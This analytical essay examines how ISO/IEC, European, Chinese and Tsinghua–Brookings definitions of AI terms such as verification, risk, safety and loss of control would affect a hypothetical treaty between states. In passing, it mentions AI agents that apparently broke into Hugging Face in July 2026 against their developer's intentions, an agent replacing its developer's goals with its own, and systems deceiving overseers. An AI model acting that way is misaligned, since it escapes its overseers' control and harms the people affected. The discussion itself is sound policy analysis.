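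They also doubt that anyone can combine the characteristics into a single score, because no ground truth exists for how trustworthy a given level of performance or explainability makes a system. If one model is more accurate and another is more explainable, no measurement shows which is more trustworthy overall. States that wanted to set a minimum trustworthiness score in an agreement would therefore have to negotiate the weight of each characteristic.

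### Verification and validation

In ISO/IEC documents, *verification* means "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's matrix of terms shows this wording in ISO/IEC 22989, TR 24028 and TR 24029-1, although it comes from a different older standard in each case. *Validation* has almost the same definition, but concerns the "requirements for a specific intended use or application". According to the notes in TR 24028, verification confirms that developers built the system right, and validation confirms that they built the right system.

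Suppose a developer builds a filter to stop a chatbot from answering dangerous questions about biology. The specification requires it to block at least 99% of 5,000 listed prompts, all in English. It blocks 4,980 of them, or 99.6%, so it passes verification. But the chatbot's users write in forty languages, and the filter blocks only 60% of the same prompts in translation. It fails validation because it does not meet the requirements of its intended use.

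An agreement that required only verification would let this filter pass. According to a note in ISO/IEC 22989, verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification", and the definition does not require the specification to be good. A developer whose filter blocks one prompt in ten could verify it against a specification that requires it to block 10%. Validation is harder to manipulate, but it depends on the intended use. The chatbot that refuses to discuss the massacre could pass validation as a history tutor for schools in State A and fail it for schools in State B.

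Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" in another sense. They set aside *validation data* during development to compare versions of a model and choose the best. A developer that reports good "validation results" may therefore mean only that it picked the highest-scoring version, before anyone tested the finished system.

The word "verifiable" in the definition of trustworthiness requires only that someone could confirm that a system meets expectations, not that anyone has. A note in TS 5723, which ISO/IEC 22989 lacks, adds that verifiability includes measurability and the possibility of demonstrating something by objective evidence. Neither document specifies who must be able to confirm that a system meets expectations, so a system could count as verifiable even if only its developer had the necessary access.

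Standards bodies treat this question as one of conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes explain that the provider, an organisation with a user's interest in the product, or an independent accredited body can do this. Both work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks that such independent bodies are competent and impartial. They argue that assessors need different testing and validation methods from developers. Assessors' methods have to give comparable, reproducible results on many different systems, and standards bodies have to agree on them internationally.

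For AI, many of those methods do not exist yet. Kuch and Kirmes point out that there is no agreed measure of robustness and no agreed threshold for calling a model robust. Assessors can examine a deep neural network only indirectly, by auditing how its developer manages it and by monitoring it in use. ISO and IEC are working on part of the problem. *International Standards on AI*, a list kept by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), includes their draft guide to designing assessment schemes for AI, ISO/IEC 42007, which was open for comment until 3 November 2026.

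### Checking a system and checking a state

In a treaty, *verification* usually means checking whether a state is keeping to the agreement. An engineer instead checks whether a system meets its specification, and usually works for the developer or has its cooperation. A treaty inspector has to consider that a government may be hiding something. If State A declares ten models and all ten meet their specifications, engineering verification has succeeded. If State A is secretly training an eleventh, it may still be breaking the agreement, and no test of the first ten would reveal this.

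Conversely, if the agreement only obliges State A to test its models and report the results, State A complies fully when it reports that a model has failed.

A hypothetical agreement between the two states contains the sentence "Each Party shall verify that its advanced AI systems meet the requirements in Annex A, and shall accept verification by the other Party." Its definitions clause gives *verification* the meaning it has in ISO/IEC 22989.

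State B's lawyers, who have worked on arms control, read the second half of the sentence as a right to visit data centres, interview staff and look for undeclared models. State A's lawyers turn to the definitions clause, where verification means confirmation through "the provision of objective evidence", so they offer a folder of test results. On the wording, State A has the better argument, because the definition contains nothing about access or undeclared systems.

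The engineers misunderstand each other as well. State A's engineers assume that State B's engineers will want to repeat the tests, so they prepare a connection for sending prompts to the declared models. State B's engineers, whose lawyers have told them that verification includes inspections, arrive with equipment to measure how much computing power the data centre uses, and State A's security staff take them for spies.

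Routine paperwork could cause another dispute. Suppose engineers at a company in State A write "verification failed" in a report because an early version of a model missed one requirement in Annex A. They fix the fault the next day, before anyone uses the model. State B obtains the report, and its lawyers read the phrase as an admission that State A has broken the agreement. The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. A minister in State B sees the words "all systems verified" in a technical summary and assures parliament that State A is complying. The summary shows only that the declared models passed their tests.

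Drafters could avoid most of this by using *testing* for the engineering activity, which TR 24029-1 already defines as running a system under specified conditions, recording the results and evaluating them. Drafters could then reserve *verification* for checks on states and define it themselves instead of using the ISO/IEC definition. Replacing *verification* with "inspection" would not be enough, because "inspection" also has a technical meaning in conformity assessment, where an assessor can inspect a dataset or a model without visiting a site. The definition would need to state what each party may do, including whether its inspectors may enter sites that the other party has not declared.

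## Risk and certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, uses the vocabulary to set requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, goals and procedures through which an organisation runs its work on AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. Nobody can be certified against a vocabulary such as ISO/IEC 22989, so negotiators may prefer 42001 if they want commitments that developers can already prove they meet.

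The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. The organisation must decide which of its activities the management system covers, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its AI risks, assess the impact of its AI on people and societies, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Annex A lists controls, which are measures for dealing with risks, and Annex B explains how to implement them.

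### Borrowed terms and new ones

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) adopts all the terms in ISO/IEC 22989 and adds 26 of its own, mostly from business management, such as *top management*, *policy*, *competence* and *corrective action*. Robustness therefore keeps a definition that no system can meet, and safety still has no definition. The standard reprints the 2018 definition of *information security* in full, so the new edition of ISO/IEC 27000 did not change the definition used here.

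ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, so only that edition applies. The definitions of *foundation model* and *large language model* in the forthcoming amendment on generative AI will not enter 42001 until 42001 is revised too.

Some of the new terms conflict with the borrowed ones. ISO/IEC 22989 defines *control* as a "purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives", as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 records in its matrix. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk". A label limits the second definition to the context of risk, but the definition would still make a weak obligation. If a treaty required developers to "apply controls, as defined in ISO/IEC 42001", they could satisfy the wording with measures that left the risk unchanged or increased it.

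The published text also contains a cross-reference error. The definition of *statement of applicability*, the document in which an organisation lists its controls and justifies its choice, cites entry 3.23 for the meaning of "controls". The correct entry is 3.21, since 3.23 defines *information security*. The error is harmless in an audit, but it shows that such mistakes can remain in a published International Standard.

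The table of contents of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists safety, security and robustness under separate headings in Annex C. The annex is informative, so it sets no requirements, and its title calls the organisation's objectives "potential". A company may therefore choose whether to make safety an objective. The annex also lists sources of risk, including complex environments, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware and the maturity of the technology. None of the headings concerns deliberate misuse of a system.

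### Risk to objectives and risk of harm

ISO/IEC 22989 defines risk in the words of ISO 31000, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so a company faces a risk in this sense whether it might sell twice as much as it planned or half as much. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on managing AI risk, also builds on ISO 31000.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as Guide 51 does. Risk in this sense is never positive and does not depend on anyone's goals.

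The two meanings can give opposite results for the same release. Suppose a company sells ambulance services a model that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The model handles 2 million calls a year. In one call in 20,000, it puts a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue, and one in ten of those patients dies because of the delay. The expected number of deaths per year is:

2,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 1/10 = 10

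The company's objective is to earn $40 million a year from the model. Its contracts limit what it has to pay to $50,000 per death, so it expects to pay:

10 × $50,000 = $500,000

That is 1.25% of the company's revenue target. If the company counts anything below 5% as low, the release is low risk relative to that objective. A regulator who assesses probability and severity expects ten deaths a year and rates the release high risk. If twice as many ambulance services buy the model, the company earns $80 million, which is a positive effect on its objective, but the expected deaths rise to 20 a year.

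Conversely, a company that stakes its future on a film recommendation app takes a large risk with its objectives but endangers almost nobody.

The ISO 31000 definition allows a company to count deaths among its risks but does not oblige it to, because a note in ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the organisation to set its own AI objectives. Defenders of the definition would object that the example is rigged, because the company has only one objective. A responsible company would adopt another, such as causing less than one death a year, and the same release would then be high risk under ISO 31000 too.

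42001 itself defines risk as just the "effect of uncertainty", without "on objectives". The shorter wording may be meant to include effects on people outside the organisation, since the standard also requires an impact assessment, and on that reading the ten deaths count. However, a note defines an effect as a deviation from what is expected. If the ambulance company expects ten deaths and ten people die, there is no deviation and so no effect. A government's lawyers might try that argument, though no sensible auditor would accept it, and according to another note, people often express risk as a combination of consequences and likelihood.

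ISO/IEC 42001 also imports the terms of ISO/IEC 22989, so two definitions of risk formally apply in it. An agreement that refers to "risk, as defined in ISO/IEC 42001" should quote the intended definition.

The longer definition is more dangerous for an agreement between states. Suppose the parties promise to "reduce the risks of advanced AI", with *risk* as defined in ISO/IEC 22989. That definition refers to objectives, and one of a government's objectives may be to stay ahead of its rival. Falling behind would then be a risk of advanced AI, and a government could claim to be keeping its promise by doubling the speed of its weapons research. A definition based on harm would make this claim harder to defend, although the government could still argue that a stronger rival would harm its people.

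### The Joint Research Centre's objection

The European Union had a practical reason to choose between the two meanings. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Commission has requested and accepted, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. When 42001 came out, many people expected it to become such a standard. The law firm DLA Piper predicted this in *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), published within a month of 42001.

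The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) why ISO/IEC standards would not be enough. It said that the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals, while existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI. In the ambulance example, the Act protects the patients, while a standard built on ISO 31000 starts from the company's objectives.

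The centre also wanted standards to set requirements for the AI system itself, because an organisation can have excellent procedures and still sell a bad system. These requirements would cover the system's whole life, from the first idea to monitoring after sale. Developers should have to show by testing, with suitable measures and thresholds, that their precautions work. A document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, because it sets no requirements. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894, however it defines risk, because its scope, as given in CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), is to provide guidance that any organisation can customise.

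According to its disclaimer, the brief does not necessarily represent the European Commission's position, but the Commission agrees with it on 42001. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards states that the "goals and definitions" of 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued in *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024) that European standards should be compatible with those of ISO and IEC, since global harmonisation helps companies enter markets and prevents trade barriers. Companies already manage quality under ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 and risk under ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894. Bitkom's *Wettbewerbsfähige AI Act Normen schaffen* (2025), "Creating Competitive AI Act Standards", called for the European committee to write technical requirements that fit these practices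 instead of inventing separate quality and risk management for AI.

The Joint Research Centre's own work provides some support for this. Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* that the international standards then under consideration already covered part of what the Act required. According to the 2024 brief, ISO/IEC 42001 does have some relevant clauses that a European standard could refer to. ISO/IEC 42001 is also partly outward-looking, because the impact assessment has to cover individuals, groups and societies.

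Still, Bitkom's argument is mainly about cost. Bitkom gives good reasons not to make companies run two parallel systems, but it doesn't explain how a company that measures risk against its own aims would protect someone whose death barely affects those aims. An impact assessment would alert the ambulance company to the ten deaths but wouldn't set a limit on how many are acceptable. The Joint Research Centre has the better case on the meaning of risk, and its case is even stronger for a treaty, because governments would sign one to protect their people from other countries' AI developers, not to help those developers reach their goals.

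### What the Europeans wrote instead

JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. In 2024 it declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness with ISO/IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). It also approved a proposal for a separate European standard on quality management.

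In contrast to ISO 31000, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), describes risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". It counts damage to property or the environment only where that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, a narrower view of harm than Guide 51's.

Several of the draft's definitions would help with the hard cases in earlier sections. Under one note, reasonably foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", so it includes a biologist's use of a model to build a weapon if the developer could have foreseen it. Guide 51 is less clear on this point. The definition of misuse also includes interaction with other AI systems. The draft takes its definition of *AI system* from the AI Act, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", whereas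 ISO/IEC 22989 refers to "human-defined" ones. An agent that has replaced its developer's goals with its own therefore remains an AI system under the draft.

The drafters still drew on ISO and IEC. They adapted their definition of *risk management* from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which deals with the safety of medical devices, and took another term from ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for such devices. Their definition of *verification* has the same wording as in ISO/IEC 22989. They rejected the business-management tradition of ISO 31000 in favour of the product-safety tradition, and both exist inside ISO and IEC. This is encouraging for an agreement, because negotiators who want the harm-based meaning of risk can cite Guide 51 instead of asking China or the United States to accept a European invention.

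But the European draft also "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could still reach different verdicts on the same model, as the two states did with the insulin system.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, has a different purpose and would work poorly outside the EU. In the October 2025 draft, quality "can be understood as compliance" with everything the AI Act requires of providers. A Chinese or American company would therefore have good quality management to the extent that it obeyed European law. This definition is reasonable in a standard written to support the Act, but neither China nor the United States would accept it as a common definition.

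In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft standard, Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to select from the list in 42001. The draft has an annex that matches its clauses to those of 42001, so companies already using 42001 can see what they still have to do. This partly meets Bitkom's concern.

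By late 2026, the European standard EN 18286 was finished, but the European risk management standard was still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286 in July as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as applicable since 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German public could comment on the draft risk management standard until 11 November 2026, so its definitions may change.

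The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which gives companies more time to comply.

DLA Piper's prediction was half right. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, but it does not give the presumption of conformity with the AI Act that companies had hoped for. A European company can hold a certificate under the standard and still have to show separately that it meets the Act.

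### What a certificate shows

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is some evidence of how a company manages its AI. A developer is unlikely to manage its risks well if it has never written them down, and once it has, others can hold it to what it wrote.

But a certificate gives little information about any particular model, partly because the organisation determines the "boundaries and applicability" of its own management system. A developer could certify the division that sells a customer-service chatbot and leave out the laboratory that trains its most capable models. It would have to document this scope, and the certificate would be accurate, but a minister who read only that the company was "certified under ISO/IEC 42001" could easily assume that the certificate covered the whole company.

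The organisation also selects its controls. It has to explain why it has left out any Annex A control, and it may add others. Suppose two developers find that their models give dangerous help with biology in 5% of tests. One decides that this is unacceptable and delays its release for six months. The other records the figure, has a senior manager accept the risk and releases the model the next day. Both could pass the audit and receive the same certificate if they followed their own documented procedures.

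An audit under ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to involve anyone independent. The definition includes internal audits, which the organisation conducts itself or has an outside firm conduct on its behalf. An agreement that required developers to "undergo audits, as defined in ISO/IEC 42001" would therefore allow them to audit themselves. To rule this out, the agreement would have to specify third-party audits, and probably also who may choose the auditor.

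Large American developers already hold certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four of its services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

If an American and a Chinese developer both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, auditors have checked them against the same numbered requirements. The two companies would then agree on paperwork and responsibilities, which would be unusual in a field where their governments agree on so little. But the certificates would not show that the companies, still less their governments, tolerate the same risks.

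The paperwork could still be useful to inspectors. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers with other ISO management standards, such as the one on information security, so an inspector who knew one of them would know where to look. At any certified company, the inspector could ask for the documented scope, the statement of applicability and the latest risk and impact assessments. The scope would show whether the company had left out its most capable model.

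## The definitions in Chinese

Chinese technical writing commonly uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Engineers in China know the difference, and in established fields they express it by adding a word, as in *gongneng anquan* (功能安全, functional safety) and *xinxi anquan* (信息安全, information security). But *anquan* alone is ambiguous, and *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全) can mean AI safety, AI security or both. If one inspector asked a Chinese company for its safety assessment and another asked for its security assessment, they could therefore receive the same documents.

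The slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe", which Zhao quotes from work on critical systems, stops making sense in Chinese, where it becomes "if it is not *anquan*, it is not *anquan*". When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a reader who saw both names translated with *anquan* would not have noticed.

Something similar seems to have happened to the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness. In July 2024 the China Federation of Electronics and Information Industry published T/CFEII 0019-2024, a voluntary guideline on managing AI, which takes its definition of trustworthiness from TR 24028. The English note to that definition lists twelve characteristics, including security and safety, but the Chinese note lists ten. *Anquan* appears where the English has security, and safety is missing. Usability is also missing, probably because the Chinese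 word for availability, *keyongxing* (可用性), can also mean usability. A treaty that listed safety and security separately in English could lose one of them in Chinese in the same way.

Suppose the English text of an agreement obliges each party to "ensure the safety of its advanced AI systems", and the Chinese text translates "safety" as *anquan*. If a thief copied the weights of a Chinese model and nobody was hurt, this would hardly be a failure of safety in English, but it would be a failure of *anquan*, which also commonly means "security". The Chinese text therefore imposes a broader obligation than the English one. International law has rules for interpreting treaties in several languages, but it would be better for the drafters to avoid the discrepancy.

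### A second word for security

In May 2026, Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, proposed that Chinese scientists and engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. Information security, for example, would become *xinxi anbao*. The word *anbao* is already used outside computing. China's embassy in Peru has an *anbao* arrangement with the Peruvian police and Chinese companies to protect people and projects there. Zhao also considers *anfang* (安防), but finds it too narrow for cryptography or protecting model weights because it suggests burglar alarms and cameras.

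Zhao illustrates the use of the second word, *anbao*, with a self-driving car that an attacker alters through a software update. Zhao argues that if the review documents call this an *anbao* problem instead of an *anquan* problem, reviewers are more likely to look beyond the maker's list of hazards and ask who might attack the car, how it verifies the signature on an update and how the maker protects its supply chain. Zhao claims only that the vocabulary makes Chinese reviewers less likely to ask these questions, not that they cannot think of them. This is plausible, but the example is hypothetical, and Zhao cites no real review that went wrong for this reason.

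Zhao answers three objections. The strongest, in Zhao's view, is that it is too late to change, because *anquan* is already in laws, standards, textbooks and the names of academic fields. Under the proposal, existing names would stay. An author citing China's Cybersecurity Law would use its official title, with *anquan*, and could add a note explaining the new term. Only new papers, textbooks, glossaries and project documents would use the new term. Zhao adds that the established use of *anquan* makes the change more urgent, because the ambiguity gets built into checklists and database fields, where no one is present to explain which meaning applies.

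The second objection is that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term. Zhao accepts this, but points out that "firewall" came from building and "sandbox" from children's play. The third objection is that safety and security are too closely connected to separate. Zhao replies that people need two words to study the connection.

The reply to the first objection has a drawback. For years, readers would see both *xinxi anquan* and *xinxi anbao* used for the same idea, and whenever they saw *anquan* alone they would have to work out whether the author had adopted the proposal. An agreement between states would avoid this problem, because its definitions clause could fix the meaning of both words from the start, whatever Chinese engineers decided.

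However, a second word would not settle whether misuse is a safety or a security problem. Zhao describes safety as freedom from intolerable harm not caused by an adversary, and lists abuse among the threats to security. An AI system that helps a biologist build a weapon would then be an *anbao* problem, whereas under the broad reading of Guide 51 it is a safety problem. A state that had promised only *anquan* in the new, narrower sense could argue that its promise didn't cover biological weapons.

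Chinese is more precise than English about misuse. *Wuyong* (误用) means using something wrongly, and *lanyong* (滥用) means abusing it. Zhao's Chinese text lists foreseeable *wuyong* as a source of safety risk and *lanyong* as a threat to security, but the English version translates both as "misuse". If the Chinese text of an agreement translated "reasonably foreseeable misuse" with *wuyong* alone, a government that wanted to exclude deliberate attackers could cite that wording. Using both words would cover both meanings.

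### The nuclear precedent

Chinese officials already use *anbao* for nuclear security, a field in which states have agreements with one another. In its Chinese documents, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls nuclear safety *he anquan* (核安全) and nuclear security *he anbao* (核安保). The first concerns accidents and protection from radiation, and the second theft, sabotage and other deliberate unauthorised acts. China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center also has *he anbao* in its Chinese name. Chinese negotiators who accepted *anbao* in an agreement on AI would therefore be following official usage, not just one academic's proposal.

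The nuclear case also shows that the distinction is easily lost. Chinese officials and newspapers called the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 *he anquan* summits, although the meetings were about keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. An agreement could likewise be described to the Chinese public as one on *anquan*, even if its text used the two words correctly throughout.

Other languages distinguish safety from security in still other ways. In general use, German *Sicherheit* and Russian *bezopasnost* (безопасность) each mean both. For nuclear security, German officials use a related word, *Sicherung*, while the IAEA's Russian texts add the word for "physical" to nuclear *bezopasnost*. French has two words, but their meanings depend on the field. *Sûreté* means safety in a nuclear power plant and security at an airport.

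### China's own terminology standard

China has a national vocabulary for AI, GB/T 41867-2022. The Standardization Administration of China and its parent agency published it on 12 October 2022, three months after ISO/IEC 22989, and it took effect on 1 May 2023. The prefix GB/T means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory.

The Chinese standard, GB/T 41867, is a separate text, not an adoption of ISO/IEC 22989. The United States has an identical national adoption, according to ANSI's web store, and the South Korean standard listed by a Chinese standards library includes the ISO/IEC number in its own number. GB/T 41867 has its own number and structure, and its foreword, in a rough translation by the vendor ChineseStandard.net, does not describe it as an adoption of any international standard. A reference to "ISO/IEC 22989 as adopted by each party" would therefore not cover it.

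The two vocabularies are still closely related. Several definitions in GB/T 41867 are almost word-for-word translations of the ISO/IEC ones. Its drafters include a Cao Xiaoqi, presumably the Xiaoqi Cao who edits the ISO/IEC specification on controllability. Huawei, Baidu, Tsinghua University, IBM's Chinese subsidiary and the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology also took part in the drafting.

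The table compares four definitions with their English counterparts. The first two come from GB/T 41867, and the other two come from the federation's guideline. The guideline quotes the national standard's definition of robustness but adapts its definitions of security and risk from ISO/IEC documents.

| Term | Chinese definition, translated | ISO/IEC definition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | An engineered system that produces outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for given human-defined goals | A system that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | None of substance |
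| Robustness | The characteristic that a system maintains its level of performance under any circumstances | The "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" | A characteristic instead of an ability |
| Security (*anquanxing*) | A system's ability to avoid malicious attack, protect data or prevent unauthorised access | The degree to which a system protects information and gives each person the appropriate access (TR 24028) | Adds attackers and omits rightful access |
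| Risk | The effect of AI's uncertainty on tasks and goals | The "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | The uncertainty has to be AI's own |

Like the English definition of robustness, the Chinese one is impossible to meet. It may be slightly stricter, since a system could have the ability to maintain its performance and still sometimes fail to do so.

The change to the definition of security matters more. The Chinese version covers only keeping people out, so a company that locked a treaty inspector out of its test logs would not make its system less secure, although it would under TR 24028. The word "or" also weakens the definition. Read literally, it means that a system that protects its data could count as secure even if it could not withstand an attack.

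Under the Chinese definition of risk, the uncertainty has to come from the AI itself, which would make it harder for a government to count falling behind a rival as a risk of advanced AI.

GB/T 41867 groups robustness with fairness, explainability and ethics under a heading that the vendor translates as "Safety/ethics related terms". The Chinese word is presumably *anquan*, so "Security/ethics" would be an equally good translation. The Chinese standard also defines some hardware that ISO/IEC 22989 does not, including AI servers and the *AI cluster*, a collection of computing units under unified control. These definitions could be useful in an agreement to limit computing power.

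Other Chinese standards do not use *anquan* consistently. T/CFEII 0019-2024 translates *anquanxing* (安全性), the noun for the property of being *anquan*, as "security". T/CICC 35018-2025, a standard on complex intelligent systems from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, uses the same noun for functional safety in its title, but the first three standards it cites are on cybersecurity.

T/CFEII 0019-2024 includes the principle of *wuhaixing* (无害性), or harmlessness, which means that AI should not harm people, society or the environment, and should not be open to malicious use. This is broader than Guide 51, which does not mention society. But under the guideline's clause on testing, developers should check what a model writes for sensitive information, falsehoods and breaches of ethics, and a model could pass those checks and still cause physical harm, for example by crashing a car.

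China had not replaced GB/T 41867 by early 2026. ChineseStandard.net listed the 2022 edition as valid in October 2025, and China's national cybersecurity standards committee still relied on it in a draft guide to AI applications, TC260-PG-2026NA, in January 2026. The draft has an annex of 14 terms, four of them quoted from GB/T 41867. These include *agent*, *data poisoning* and *adversarial attack*, but not *anquan*, which the draft uses for both safety and security. Its clause on *anquan* tests covers whether a machine can avoid collisions (safety) and whether a model contains a backdoor that an attacker could use (security).

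The Chinese committee translated its definition of *foundation model* from the draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 before ISO and IEC had published the amendment. The translation leaves out the word "readily", so a model that engineers could adapt to other tasks only after a year of work would count as a foundation model in Chinese, but probably not in English. The draft guide also defines *large model*, with a note that such models generally have at least 100 million parameters. That threshold is very low, but it is more specific than the ISO/IEC definitions of *foundation model* and *robustness*, which give no number.

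### The Tsinghua and Brookings glossaries

American and Chinese experts have already tried to compare their vocabularies. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to a speaker at a Brookings (2025) event, the participants found early on that they had no shared definitions of important terms, which made it hard to understand each other's views precisely.

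They responded with two glossaries, one written by the American experts and the other by the Chinese experts, both dated 30 August 2024. *China Daily*'s description of the result as a shared glossary is therefore misleading. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the aim was to let each side understand what the other meant, and that none of its definitions is official. Dong Ting of Tsinghua told *China Daily* that the exercise is also about "understanding why we define things differently".

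For a second round of definitions, the two sides proposed 20 terms on AI risk at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings published its nine definitions that March and added one more term in January 2026. The dialogue had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In May 2026, the two countries' presidents agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Its negotiators could use the glossaries to identify likely misunderstandings.

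The Chinese glossary of August 2024 has 26 entries. It takes its definitions of *AI cluster*, *machine learning* and *deep learning* from GB/T 41867, and the stages of an AI system's life cycle from ISO/IEC 22989. The American entries rely mainly on Pentagon documents, and the one on trustworthy AI does not use the ISO/IEC definition. ISO/IEC wording therefore entered the dialogue mostly from the Chinese side, even though an American body runs SC 42's secretariat.

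Neither glossary defines safety or security. As a result, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the English version of the Chinese text, translates *anquan* in two ways. In one entry, people must be able to use autonomous weapons "safely", and in another the weapons must be "secure". An American reader would think that China had set two different conditions.

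Security is also part of the Chinese definitions of *reliability* and *predictability*, which both include some resistance to malicious attacks. The ISO/IEC definition of reliability requires only consistent intended behaviour and results, so a model that worked perfectly until someone attacked it could be reliable under that definition but not under the Chinese one.

The two glossaries differ on several terms that an agreement would probably need:

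| Term | Tsinghua CISS | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | People can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate the system, and a human has final responsibility | People can understand, regulate and manage the system's decision-making and output |
| Transparency | People can clearly understand how the system works, but without harm to national interests | The extent to which information about the system is available to individuals |
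| Loss of control | The system does not follow the objectives people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene | People "are unable to direct or oversee" the system, for example because it deceives them |

The ISO/IEC definition of controllability leaves a gap by allowing "another external agent" to intervene. The Chinese entry fills it by equating controllability with human control, so having a second program supervise the model would not be enough. The American entry requires people to understand how the system makes decisions, which nobody fully does for a large language model. Shutting a system down comes under a different American term, *governability*. If an agreement required "controllable" systems without defining the term, the Chinese side might build an off switch while the American side studied the model's reasoning.

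The Chinese condition on transparency would be a problem for inspections. A government could withhold a model's training records on the grounds that disclosure would harm its national interests, and still call the model transparent.

The glossaries also differ widely on autonomous weapons. The American one defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Chinese one quotes China's position at the United Nations, which would ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. These have at least these five features: they are lethal, work without any human involvement, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that people cannot predict. A drone that chose a person and fired on its own would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it would not meet the Chinese conditions for a ban if an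 operator could call it back.

Brookings sets numerical thresholds for some risks. It calls a risk *catastrophic* if it would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or make at least half of the country's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Numbers make disputes easier to settle, but a fifth of the population is a very high threshold. An epidemic that began with help from an AI model and killed a million Americans, about 0.3% of the population, would not be catastrophic by this definition unless many more people suffered permanent harm.

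The Chinese definition of loss of control is broader than the American one. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang found no established definition in Chinese and wrote one. Under the first half of that definition, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were out of control as soon as they departed from what OpenAI intended, even if staff could have shut them down. Under the American definition, whether they were out of control depends on whether staff were unable to oversee them or merely failed to. But the Chinese definition also covers a chatbot that gives someone the wrong train time, so a duty to report every loss of control would produce millions of reports.

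Li's entry, drawing on China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, also says that terrorists learning from an AI system how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons is a form of loss of control. Most English speakers would call this misuse, and the American entry has nothing similar. If both governments promised to prevent loss of control, China could accuse the United States of a breach because an American model had helped a terrorist, and the United States could answer that the model had been under control throughout.

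Finally, Tsinghua CISS suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses for a state's control over armed groups. A state has *overall control* if it funds or equips a group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has *effective control* of particular acts only if it gave direct orders for them. Li proposes replacing the armed group with an AI system. But lawyers use these tests to decide whether a state is responsible for what a group did. OpenAI did not order its agents to attack anyone, so it did not have effective control of the attack. If an agreement used the effective control test, a state that lost more control of its AI systems would be responsible for less of what they did.

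## How the United States and the European Union use the definitions, and whether the committee is neutral

American and European officials already use some of the ISO/IEC definitions, though both have replaced others with their own. The clearest American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST, the American standards agency, released it in January 2023.

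### What NIST took from TS 5723

NIST quotes TS 5723 for its definitions of accuracy and robustness. According to *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the law firm Metaverse Law, NIST also took its definition of safety from TS 5723. For security, NIST used its own earlier frameworks on cybersecurity and risk management.

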